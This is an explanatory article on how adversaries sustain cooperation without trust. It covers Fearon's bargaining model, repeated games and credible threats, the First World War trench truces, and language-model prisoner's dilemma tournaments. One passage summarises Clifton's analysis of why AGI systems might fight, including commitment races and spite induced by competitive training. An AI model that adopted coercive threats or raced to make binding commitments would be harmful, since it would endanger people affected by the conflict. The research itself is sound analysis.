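# Cooperation between adversarial AI agents without mutual trust: reputation, threats and repeated encounters

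## Why enemies who do not trust each other may still refuse to fight

Cooperation between adversaries is restraint among agents whose interests conflict. Two firms may avoid a price war that would ruin both, and two states may keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, while remaining hostile. Game theorists, economists and political scientists have studied such cases since the middle of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence researchers began more recently, because software agents with different owners and goals now interact in markets and on networks. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9 per cent in a very short time and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major role.

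Adversaries are agents with conflicting goals. Each would gain if the other lost, but both would be better off avoiding a damaging fight. They usually lack trust, which is the belief that another agent will keep the peace even when it would gain by breaking it, and often no court or police force can make them keep it. They may still reach a self-enforcing peace, which lasts without goodwill or an outside enforcer because each side sees that it does better by keeping the peace than by breaking it.

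In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) argued that war can be rational, in the sense that it can serve a person's best interests given what that person knows. He thought that people who dismiss war as irrational give up looking for the incentives behind it.

### What a fight destroys

Two sides can agree to hold back only if holding back leaves more to share than fighting does. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this into a small model that most later work on the subject builds on. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War also causes losses of c_A for A and c_B for B, so on average A can expect p − c_A from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − c_A, and B prefers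 peace if A's share is smaller than p + c_B. The range between those two points is called the bargaining range, and both sides prefer any division within it to fighting.

If A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, then A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than fight. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 matches the odds of battle and leaves each side 0.1 better off than war would.

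The width of the range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, and does not depend on the balance of strength. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.8 and 1, but it is still 0.2 wide, and B can still hope to keep up to a fifth of the prize. A weak party therefore has something to bargain with as long as fighting it would be costly for its opponent.

If war had no costs, the range would shrink to a single point. Any split that A preferred to war would be worse than war for B. This is a zero-sum game, like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree on. In Fearon's model, c measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so a state that cares enormously about winning has a small c even if the war would kill many of its people.

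The result assumes that the odds of victory have some true value, that neither side likes risk, and that the prize can be split finely. Fearon thought none of these assumptions was demanding. A leader who liked risk for its own sake would be like a compulsive gambler and would keep taking chances until the state was lost.

### Why rational sides fight anyway

If acceptable splits exist whenever war is costly, we need to explain why adversaries ever fail to agree on one. Fearon found two convincing reasons. The sides may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. A third, weaker reason is that the stakes may be indivisible.

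Private information can keep two sides from seeing the deals that both would prefer to war. In one of Fearon's examples, two sides bargain over $100, and either can choose a war that costs each of them $20. If both know the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If each is sure of winning, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much.

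The two sides could tell each other what they know before fighting, but neither has reason to believe the other. In the earlier example, suppose A does not know whether a war would cost B 0.1 or 0.35 and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.7, B will give in either way. If A demands 0.95, B will give in only if its costs are high. If they are low, there will be a war, from which A expects 0.5. The larger demand brings A 0.725 on average, compared with a safe 0.7, so a rational A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. A low-cost B would like to warn A that it will fight, but a high-cost B would send the same warning. Fearon proved that in his version of this game, talk alone does not change the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. His historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan's army was better than most Russians supposed, but the Japanese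 could not have convinced them by saying so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

Ignorance of an opponent's strength or determination may start a war, but it does not explain why long wars continue. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of combat, both sides know each other's strength and determination fairly well, yet they keep fighting. Powell also argues that Britain moved towards war in the summer of 1939 as it became more certain about what Hitler wanted. Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's firmness in a crisis that their own side was more likely to lose.

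Powell's candidate, and Fearon's second reason, is the inability to commit. Both sides know the range of settlements they would both accept, but they cannot settle within it because at least one of them would gain by breaking the agreement later. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer mutual peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise. Repeated dealings do not help, since a man shot in the back cannot retaliate in a later round.

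States face a milder version of this problem when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.55 if B attacks, and war costs each side 0.1, as before. A will now attack if its share is less than 0.55, and B will attack if A's share is more than 0.65. The range of peaceful splits has narrowed from 0.2 to 0.1. If the advantage grows, so that A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks and 0.45 when B does, A needs at least 0.65 but B will let it have only 0.55. Many splits are still better for both than war, but none is self-enforcing. In general, peace can hold only if the gap between A's two probabilities of winning is no more than c_A + c_B.

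Political scientists often trace the fear behind such attacks to the security dilemma: the steps one state takes to make itself safer, such as building up its arms, make another state less safe. In the most severe cases, each side fears being attacked first, which gives it a reason to attack. Fearon objected that the dilemma alone does not explain war, because it does not show why the two states could not reach a bargain. He also doubted that the advantage of striking first had by itself ruled out every bargain in July 1914, since the European powers had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that this advantage narrowed the range of bargains both sides would prefer to war, so that other problems were enough to prevent agreement. A related commitment problem arises when power is shifting, because a side that is growing stronger cannot easily make a believable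 promise not to demand more later.

Fear can lead two agents to fight even when neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The standard model is the Stag Hunt. In the version given in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, each agent gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 2 and its victim gets 0. Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, and with these numbers it should attack if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. Talking may not solve this problem, although Fearon thought two states could solve it that way. An agent that has decided to attack would also announce peaceful intentions, because it gets 2 if the other holds back and only 1 if the other attacks too.

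The third reason, indivisible stakes, has held up least well. Even when the parties cannot divide a throne or a holy site, they can make side payments, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Clifton gives a version of the lottery, adapted from Powell. If both countries trust a simulator in which country A wins 60 per cent of the time, they can let a single run decide who gets the territory and avoid the losses of a war. But the loser may refuse to hand over the territory if it can still fight and thinks fighting is worthwhile. Powell concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and the argument looks sound.

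Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Such systems might have remedies that states lack. An AGI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, and two AGIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But Clifton gives reasons these remedies might fail. An AGI that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind a rival that does not. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. And the only way to work out how willing a very complex system is to fight may be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

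He also adds his own cause, miscoordination. Two agents can each commit, before they know what the other has done, to rejecting anything below a certain share, and their demands may add up to more than the prize. Better ways to make binding promises do not solve this problem and may make it worse.

Clifton's remaining worry is spiteful agents, who count their opponents' losses as gains and so hardly mind conflict. If A and B from the earlier example each valued the other's loss as highly as their own gain, A would hold out for 0.6, B would concede no more than 0.6, and the range would disappear. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but he notes that training agents to beat their opponents, instead of to do well in absolute terms, could make them more spiteful. The whole argument is theoretical, with no experiments behind it, and it assumes that an AGI consistently maximises expected value.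 In his earlier agenda, Clifton concedes that trained systems may instead rely on a messy collection of heuristics.

### What the next encounter changes

Repetition can get round some commitment problems, provided that the first blow is not fatal. The usual way to show it is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. To cooperate here is to hold back, and to defect is to attack or cheat. With the payoffs most often used, A's first in each cell, the game looks like this:

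| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A defects, B reasons in the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Even if A knew that B would cooperate, A would still defect, and would gain more by doing so than if B defected.

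If the agents play repeatedly, the effect depends on the weight of the future, δ. This is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round matters to an agent relative to the current one. δ combines the agent's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that values the next round at 90 per cent of the current one, and sees an 80 per cent chance of it happening, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

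Grim trigger is the strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. If both sides play it, each gets 3 in every round, and the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player that defects today gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because the opponent never cooperates again:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, and rearranging gives

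δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted losses add up to exactly 2. Each side needs only to expect that defecting will end the cooperation it benefits from, and doesn't have to rely on the other's good character.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which lowers it to one third. Aumann's lecture has a much harsher game, in which one player can either split evenly, for 10 each, or grab 100 and leave the other 1. The victim can respond only by reducing both players' payoffs to zero in the following years. The player who grabs gains 90 at once but then loses 10 a year, so δ must be at least 0.9 to deter the grab. Aumann concluded that impatience makes peace harder to keep. Players who must have results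 at once give little weight to the future retaliation that would otherwise deter them.

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Tit for tat is more forgiving. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and Axelrod (1984) made it famous through its success in computer tournaments. This forgiveness makes a brief defection more tempting. A player facing tit for tat can defect once, cooperate in the next round while being punished, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds the player gets 5 + 0δ, compared with 3 + 3δ from steady cooperation. The player therefore gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, so cooperating is at least as good only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. A δ of 0.5 is enough to deter permanent defection under either strategy, but tit for tat needs the higher value to deter a single defection followed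 by a return to cooperation. Two agents with a δ of 0.6 would therefore keep the peace under grim trigger but not under tit for tat.

The folk theorem generalises these results. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any outcome that is possible in the game and gives each player more than the others could limit it to by acting together. Aumann sums this up by saying that repetition acts as an enforcement mechanism.

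The theorem, often cited as good news, also covers bad outcomes. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Lopsided arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose A defects in every other round while B always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. A averages 4 a round and B averages only 1.5, but B would get 1 a round from mutual defection, and with a δ of 0.85 it does better to accept the arrangement. The theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the players end up in, if any. Conitzer and Oesterheld count this among the main weaknesses of repetition as a way to achieve cooperation. They mention another weakness, which Conitzer and a co-author found in a model of players on a social network where news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. As conditions gradually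 changed, the group able to sustain cooperation could drop suddenly from everyone to no one.

Cooperation that depends on future encounters can break down when both players know which round is the last. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In round nine each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating cannot be rewarded and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this unraveling. It requires a fixed last round that both players know about, whereas the chance that the game may end at any time only lowers δ. It also depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is already an equilibrium of a single round, so two players who expect restraint from each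 other can maintain it through the last round. The argument also assumes that each player is certain the other will reason this way, an assumption that reputation models relax. Some conflicts have no second round. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, which can be fought only once.

### When a threat is worth believing

The threat of punishment sustains cooperation in a repeated game. Aumann compares this to the mutually assured destruction of the cold war and claims that bombers carrying nuclear weapons, in the air around the clock, prevented a "hot" war that disarmament would have brought on. His lecture gives no evidence for that historical claim. The theory supports the weaker claim that a threat can keep the peace if it is credible, meaning that the other side expects it to be carried out, either because doing so would benefit the threatener or because the threatener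 has bound itself to do so.

A two-move game shows why it is hard to make a threat believable. A threatener demands 4 units from a target, which either hands them over or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat or do nothing. Carrying it out makes the target lose 10 units and the threatener lose 1, while doing nothing leaves both as they were. The threatener therefore does nothing, and the target can work this out beforehand, so it refuses.

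There is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium in which the target pays. If the threatener plans to punish any refusal, the target's best reply is to pay, and the threatener loses nothing by planning this because it never has to carry out the punishment. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must be an equilibrium of the whole game and of every part that could be reached, even parts the players expect to avoid. The plan to punish fails this requirement because, after a refusal, the threatener would not want to go through with it. People do not always behave as this theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, they regularly reject insultingly small shares of a sum of money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

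Among strategies for repeated play, grim trigger passes the same test, because once both sides have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that tit for tat fails it. After a single defection by B, two tit-for-tat players alternate between defecting and cooperating, so A gets 5, then 0, then 5 again. If A cooperated instead of retaliating, it would get 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 2/3. Tit for tat can deter defection only above that same threshold, so an agent patient enough to be deterred would also rather not punish.

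Aumann describes a way to make threats credible in any game. A player punishes an offence only until it has become unprofitable, and if he fails to punish it, the other player punishes him. Aumann gives the example of a speeding driver who does not offer the policeman a bribe. The policeman would refuse it for fear that the driver might report him, and the driver would report him for fear of being reported for keeping quiet. Using rules like these, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved that the folk theorem still holds when every threat has to be credible.

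That route is unavailable in a one-shot encounter, but a threatener has two others, commitment and reputation. Commitment is a step by which an agent removes or penalises its own later options, so that others can count on what it will do. If the threatener in the example deposits 2 with a third party, to be forfeited if it backs down, it would lose 2 by backing down and 1 by carrying out the threat. The threat is now credible, and a target that understands this gives up 4 to avoid losing 10. When no sane leader would deliberately take the final step, a state can instead use brinkmanship, which means raising the risk that events will get out of control.

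A target can also commit itself, and visibly binding itself never to pay makes the threat pointless if it does so first. This contest resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's version, each gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other sees it in time, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash. Clifton fears that AI agents, or the people in charge of them, could end up racing to commit first. He is unsure whether more transparency would help, because a driver has less reason to throw out the wheel if nobody can see it.

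An agent's reputation is what others expect of it based on its past conduct. It may be known for keeping agreements or for carrying out threats. The threatener above loses 1 today by punishing a refusal, but if this leads even one later target to hand over 4 in the next round, the punishment is worthwhile once δ exceeds a quarter. Fearon lists the desire for such a reputation among the causes of war. Commentators have used it to explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam, and he suggests that the Finns and the Chechens fought much larger opponents, in wars they were bound to lose, to become known as hard to subdue.

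## Truces between enemy trenches, 1914 to 1918

The best-known historical example of a self-enforcing peace comes from the trenches of the First World War. Between the big battles on the Western Front in France and Belgium, many units on both sides avoided killing each other, even though their generals wanted them to fight and no outside authority could hold the enemy to a bargain. One British staff officer was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British troops ignored them. He concluded that both sides believed in "live and let live", and historians now use that name for the system.

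Most of the evidence comes from Tony Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), on which Axelrod based his chapter in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. According to Axelrod, Ashworth used diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, with an average of more than three sources per division. He used less French and German material, so the evidence is mainly British. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of the book, small-scale fighting made up 90 per cent of the time soldiers spent in combat. Soldiers had some choice about how hard to fight in these smaller actions.

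Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) cites this figure against Axelrod's use of the case. Some truces were complete ceasefires, while others covered only mealtimes or certain safe areas.

Axelrod treated the quiet sectors as repeated prisoner's dilemmas between battalions facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of no-man's-land. A battalion had about a thousand men, half of them in the front line at any one time. It was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for whatever came from its stretch of trench, and small enough to control its own men. It could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Axelrod reasoned that shooting to kill was better for a battalion in the short run, whatever the other side did, because killing enemy soldiers would help it survive if headquarters later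 ordered a major battle in the sector. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, which hurt both and gave neither much advantage.

For the generals, unlike the soldiers in the trenches, the war was close to zero-sum. The Allied command followed a strategy of attrition, in which equal losses counted as a gain because Germany would run out of men first.

### How the shooting stopped

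The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. Once the lines had settled, the same small units faced each other in the same place for long periods. This raised δ, the weight of the future, because a battalion that attacked would probably still be there when the enemy retaliated.

Restraint seems to have begun with meals. Quartermasters on both sides brought up rations after dark, and in November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noted that things had been quiet at that hour for a couple of nights. The ration parties had grown careless and laughed and talked on their way back. In the summer of 1915 another soldier explained that the British could easily have shelled the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts, but that the Germans would then have stopped the British from getting their own food.

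Both sides also stopped shooting in heavy rain, which made serious attacks almost impossible, and sometimes they did not start again when the weather cleared.

Permanent fighting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theory leaves open how a truce starts. A battalion that stops firing alone may be shot at. Rain and supper helped because they quietened both sides at once, so neither had to stop first. A truce could then grow to cover more hours or more kinds of weapon, and units in neighbouring sectors could copy it. Northcott and Alexandrova complain that the prisoner's dilemma does not explain how truces began, and they are right that this part of the explanation comes from the history.

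Some units arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one place, both sides set aside the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and a flag marked the spots that snipers were to leave alone. By Christmas 1914, enemy soldiers were fraternising extensively. But headquarters could easily detect open agreements. These became rare after the army court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and the truces that lasted were unspoken.

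### How a truce survived

A battalion that never fired might have looked weak, so the soldiers showed that they could do harm. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Gunners landed a few accurate shells where they would hurt nobody. These displays made the threat of retaliation credible without anyone having to carry it out.

Shelling could also become a ritual. A German soldier recalled an "evening gun" that the British fired punctually at seven o'clock, always at the same target. Some of his comrades crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. A British colonel worked out the German routine within a day or two and walked about under bombardment, to the alarm of visiting staff officers, because he knew where the next shell would fall, and at what minute. To headquarters this looked like fighting, but the men opposite could see that it was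 harmless, and also how accurately the guns could shoot.

When one side broke a truce, the other often hit back two or three times as hard. One British officer wrote that his men never used rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because three came back for every one they fired. Tit for tat would return only one, which, with the payoffs used earlier, deters a single breach only if δ is at least 2/3. If a threefold reply lowers the offender's payoff by 9 instead of 3, a δ of 2/9 is enough. Harsh retaliation could therefore restrain an opponent who cared much less about the future.

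If both sides always answered threefold, retaliation would escalate from one grenade to three, then nine, then twenty-seven. Axelrod supposed that the side at fault usually noticed the heavier reply and let the matter drop, and that exchanges also died down because many shots missed. He offered this as a probable explanation, but his account of how truces survived depends heavily on it. Breaches were common, and under grim trigger they would have ended most truces quickly.

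Artillery caused many of the difficulties in keeping truces, because the gunners were well behind the line and had much less to fear from retaliation. The infantry tried to win them over. A German artilleryman remembered the infantry giving gunners any delicacies they could spare, and British soldiers told new artillery observers they hoped the observers would not start trouble. Ashworth also describes a cleverer method, which Axelrod's chapter omits, as Northcott and Alexandrova point out. When enemy guns shelled a trench, the infantry there asked its own gunners to shell the enemy infantry, who then pressed their gunners to stop. This worked better than firing at the enemy guns, which were hard to reach.

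Rotation also threatened the truces. About every eight days a battalion changed places with one resting behind it, so a departing battalion could have attacked on its last night and left its successor to face the retaliation. But the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements. Sometimes a veteran just told a newcomer that if he left the Germans alone, they would leave him alone. This allowed a truce to outlast any one battalion's stay, because the enemy in effect faced a single long-term opponent.

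The soldiers' attitudes also changed. Axelrod tells of a British officer who was having tea opposite a Saxon unit when German shells landed without hurting anyone. A German climbed onto his parapet, shouted an apology and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod takes this as moral regret that went beyond trying to prevent retaliation, and suggests that long cooperation had changed the payoffs by making each side care about the other. He may be right, but blaming the gunners was also a sensible way to protect the truce.

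### How headquarters ended the truces

The British, French and German commands believed that tacit truces weakened morale, but they could not easily tell whether soldiers were shooting to kill or to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

Commanders could undermine the truces by moving troops in and out of the line more quickly. *When do stories work* (Gelman and Basbøll, 2014) lists this among the measures meant to keep soldiers from getting friendly with the enemy. In the model, faster rotation lowers δ, because a unit that will soon leave has less to fear from later retaliation. Careful briefings could offset some of this drop.

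Raids did far more damage to the truces. A raid was a planned attack on an enemy trench by between ten and two hundred men, with orders to kill or capture. Soldiers could not fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Ashworth retells a soldier's short story about trying. In it, a British unit under orders to raid sends a man across with some money and a stray German dog to ask whether any German will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse, provided the British give it a decent burial, and everyone is satisfied. Axelrod, however, saw no real way to cooperate with the enemy in a raid.

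First, raids removed the soldiers' freedom to hold back, because headquarters could check the results and punish restraint. Suppose the punishment cuts the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 1, the same as the payoff from constant fighting. The threshold for δ then rises to (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1, and the soldiers gain nothing by keeping the truce, however much they value the future.

Raids also made the enemy's behaviour impossible to interpret. Under a truce, each side could treat a burst of fire as a lapse or as retaliation, and respond accordingly. After a raid, the victims could not tell whether it was an isolated attack or the first of a series, and the raiders expected revenge without knowing when or where. Because headquarters decided the size of the return raid, the men could no longer let the fighting die down. By then, many also wanted to avenge dead comrades.

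According to Axelrod, the British command began its policy of raids to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. It also hoped to improve morale and inflict more losses than it suffered. Ashworth found that tunnelling under enemy trenches also disrupted truces, and that friction between front-line troops and others in the same army was an underlying cause of many breakdowns.

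### Whether it was a prisoner's dilemma

Axelrod's reading depends on his claim that shooting was advantageous in the short run. The political scientist Joanne Gowa questioned this claim in a 1986 review of his book, and the statistician Andrew Gelman has attacked it repeatedly. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) popularized a passage in which Gelman observed that firing a weapon "exposes yourself as a possible target" and that the enemy might well shoot back at the place the shot came from. His lecture slides, *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), make the stronger claim that shooting is a risk whether or not the other side shoots.

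If that is right, the order of the payoffs changes, and a soldier does better to keep his head down whether or not the enemy is firing. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium even in a single encounter, so explaining it requires neither future rounds nor threats. Instead, we need to explain why the soldiers fought at all. Gelman and Basbøll argue that commanders had to change the game to get any fighting. Gelman and Basbøll also mention a famous estimate that only a quarter of American soldiers in a position to fire in the Second World War did so, but add that it may have been fabricated.

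Neither side of this dispute uses new archival research. In Good Authority, Gelman says he has no special knowledge of the war and relies on the same book as Axelrod. Axelrod makes his case for the payoffs in a single paragraph.

Gelman and Axelrod also have different players in mind. Gelman's is a single soldier, who bears the whole risk of firing, while the benefit of a weaker enemy is spread over a thousand men and comes only if there is a battle. Axelrod's is the battalion, for which the benefit might outweigh the risk. Gelman's argument is strongest for a rifleman in the front line. It fits the artillery less well, since gunners could shell a ration road with little immediate danger to themselves. The soldier who described that temptation in 1915 said the reason to resist it was that the enemy would retaliate later. The displays of marksmanship and the threefold replies are also hard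 to explain if nobody had anything to gain by firing.

Axelrod's account of how reciprocity kept a truce going therefore holds even if the payoffs were not always those of a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not explain why most of the front had no truce. To explain that, Northcott and Alexandrova cite Ashworth, who found that truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite units.

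## Language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Axelrod based his theory of the trench truces on two computer tournaments he ran around 1980. He invited academics, and later the wider public, to send in programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the program with the highest average score won. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries.

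Matches in the first tournament had a fixed length, so a program could defect near the end without risking retaliation. For the second, Axelrod announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last. This made δ about 0.997, far above the 2/3 that tit for tat needs to deter a single defection. Sixty-three programs took part, and tit for tat won again.

Tit for tat can't beat anyone in a single match. It defects only after its opponent has defected, so the best it can do is draw. It won the tournaments because it settled into steady cooperation with most of the field, while more aggressive programs dragged each other's scores down. Axelrod credited its success to five qualities. It never defected first, it retaliated, it went back to cooperating when its opponent did, it did not try to outscore the opponent, and it was simple enough for others to understand. (Theorists later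 devised extortion strategies, which do aim to come out ahead of the opponent.)

The result also depended on which programs entered. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit for tat but has ways to break out of long feuds, won about 31 per cent. The original field was especially favourable to tit for tat, and several lesser-known programs did well against more varied opponents.

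### What one mistake does to tit for tat

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they intended. Soldiers and software sometimes don't, and game theorists call such errors noise. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
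| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Payoffs (A, B) | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The two go on taking turns to defect until somebody makes another mistake, and each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

If a second mistake makes the player who is due to defect cooperate, both go back to cooperating. If it makes the player who is due to cooperate defect, both defect from then on and get 1 each. Over a very long match with rare errors, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Rarer errors only make the pair take longer to reach these proportions. The average payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose each move by coin toss.

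Generous tit for tat shortens feuds like the one above by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If each player forgives one defection in ten, such a feud lasts about ten rounds on average. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for defecting. An opponent who defects once now expects to lose 2.7 in the next round instead of 3, so the δ needed to deter a single defection rises from 2/3 to about 0.74.

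Under contrite tit for tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without hitting back. In the example, A would cooperate in round 4, and the feud would end after each side had lost one point. This works only if A knows it was at fault. If B misread a cooperative move as a defection, A would see B's reply as an unprovoked attack, and contrition wouldn't help.

### Adding language models to the tournament

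In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. They used Axelrod's payoffs and instructed each model to maximise its total score. Before every move, the model received the rules, the match history and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short rationale and chose to cooperate or defect. Seven tournaments produced 31,949 decisions.

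The models were small or inexpensive, and most were already old when the paper appeared. The "basic" pair was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament.

In six of the tournaments, two copies of each model faced two copies of each of ten conventional programs. These included tit for tat, its generous version, grim trigger and a random player. Suspicious tit for tat opened with a defection, and an alternator switched between cooperating and defecting whatever its opponent did. Win-stay, lose-shift repeated its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changed it after 1 or 0. A prober defected early to see whether its opponent would retaliate, and a gradual strategy punished each new defection with a longer series of its own. The most sophisticated program, a Bayesian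 one, estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best reply to the most likely one.

Each tournament had five phases. In a phase, every agent played every other agent once, which meant 276 matches among the 24 agents. Payne and Alloui-Cros then changed the number of copies of each strategy according to its average score per move. They multiplied its current number by

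(strategy's score ÷ average score of all strategies)²,

rounded the result, and adjusted the total back to 24. A strategy that scored 20 per cent above average would go from two copies to 2 × 1.44 = 2.88, which rounds to three. One that scored 10 per cent above average would get 2.42 and stay at two.

Because of this rounding, fairly large differences in performance can leave the population unchanged. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12 per cent above average to gain one, or 13 per cent below to lose one. In the tournament with advanced models and a 25 per cent chance of ending each round, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros took this as a sign that 25 per cent was an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding could also explain it.

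### How the models responded to a shorter future

The models were to maximise their total score, so a point in a later round was worth as much as a point now. δ is therefore just the chance that the match continues. The three chances of ending, 10, 25 and 75 per cent, give δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and average matches of about ten rounds, four rounds and one and a third. (Payne and Alloui-Cros also stopped any match at 30 rounds, which fewer than 5 per cent of the longest kind reached.)

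Both 0.9 and 0.75 are above the thresholds for grim trigger (0.5) and tit for tat (2/3), so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in either case. At 0.25, no threat can make steady cooperation pay. The models cooperated in the following percentages of their moves:

| Tournament | δ | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models, 10% chance of ending | 0.9 | 63.1 | 80.9 | – |
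| Basic models, 25% | 0.75 | 47.3 | 80.2 | – |
| Advanced models, 10% | 0.9 | 85.2 | 87.6 | – |
| Advanced models, 25% | 0.75 | 76.8 | 87.1 | – |
| Advanced models, 75% | 0.25 | 2.2 | 95.7 | – |
| Advanced models, 10%, random player added each phase | 0.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | – |
| Mostly language models, 10% | 0.9 | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

When δ fell to 0.25, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time, in line with the theory, and grew from two copies to 16. The other eight agents played suspicious tit for tat. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

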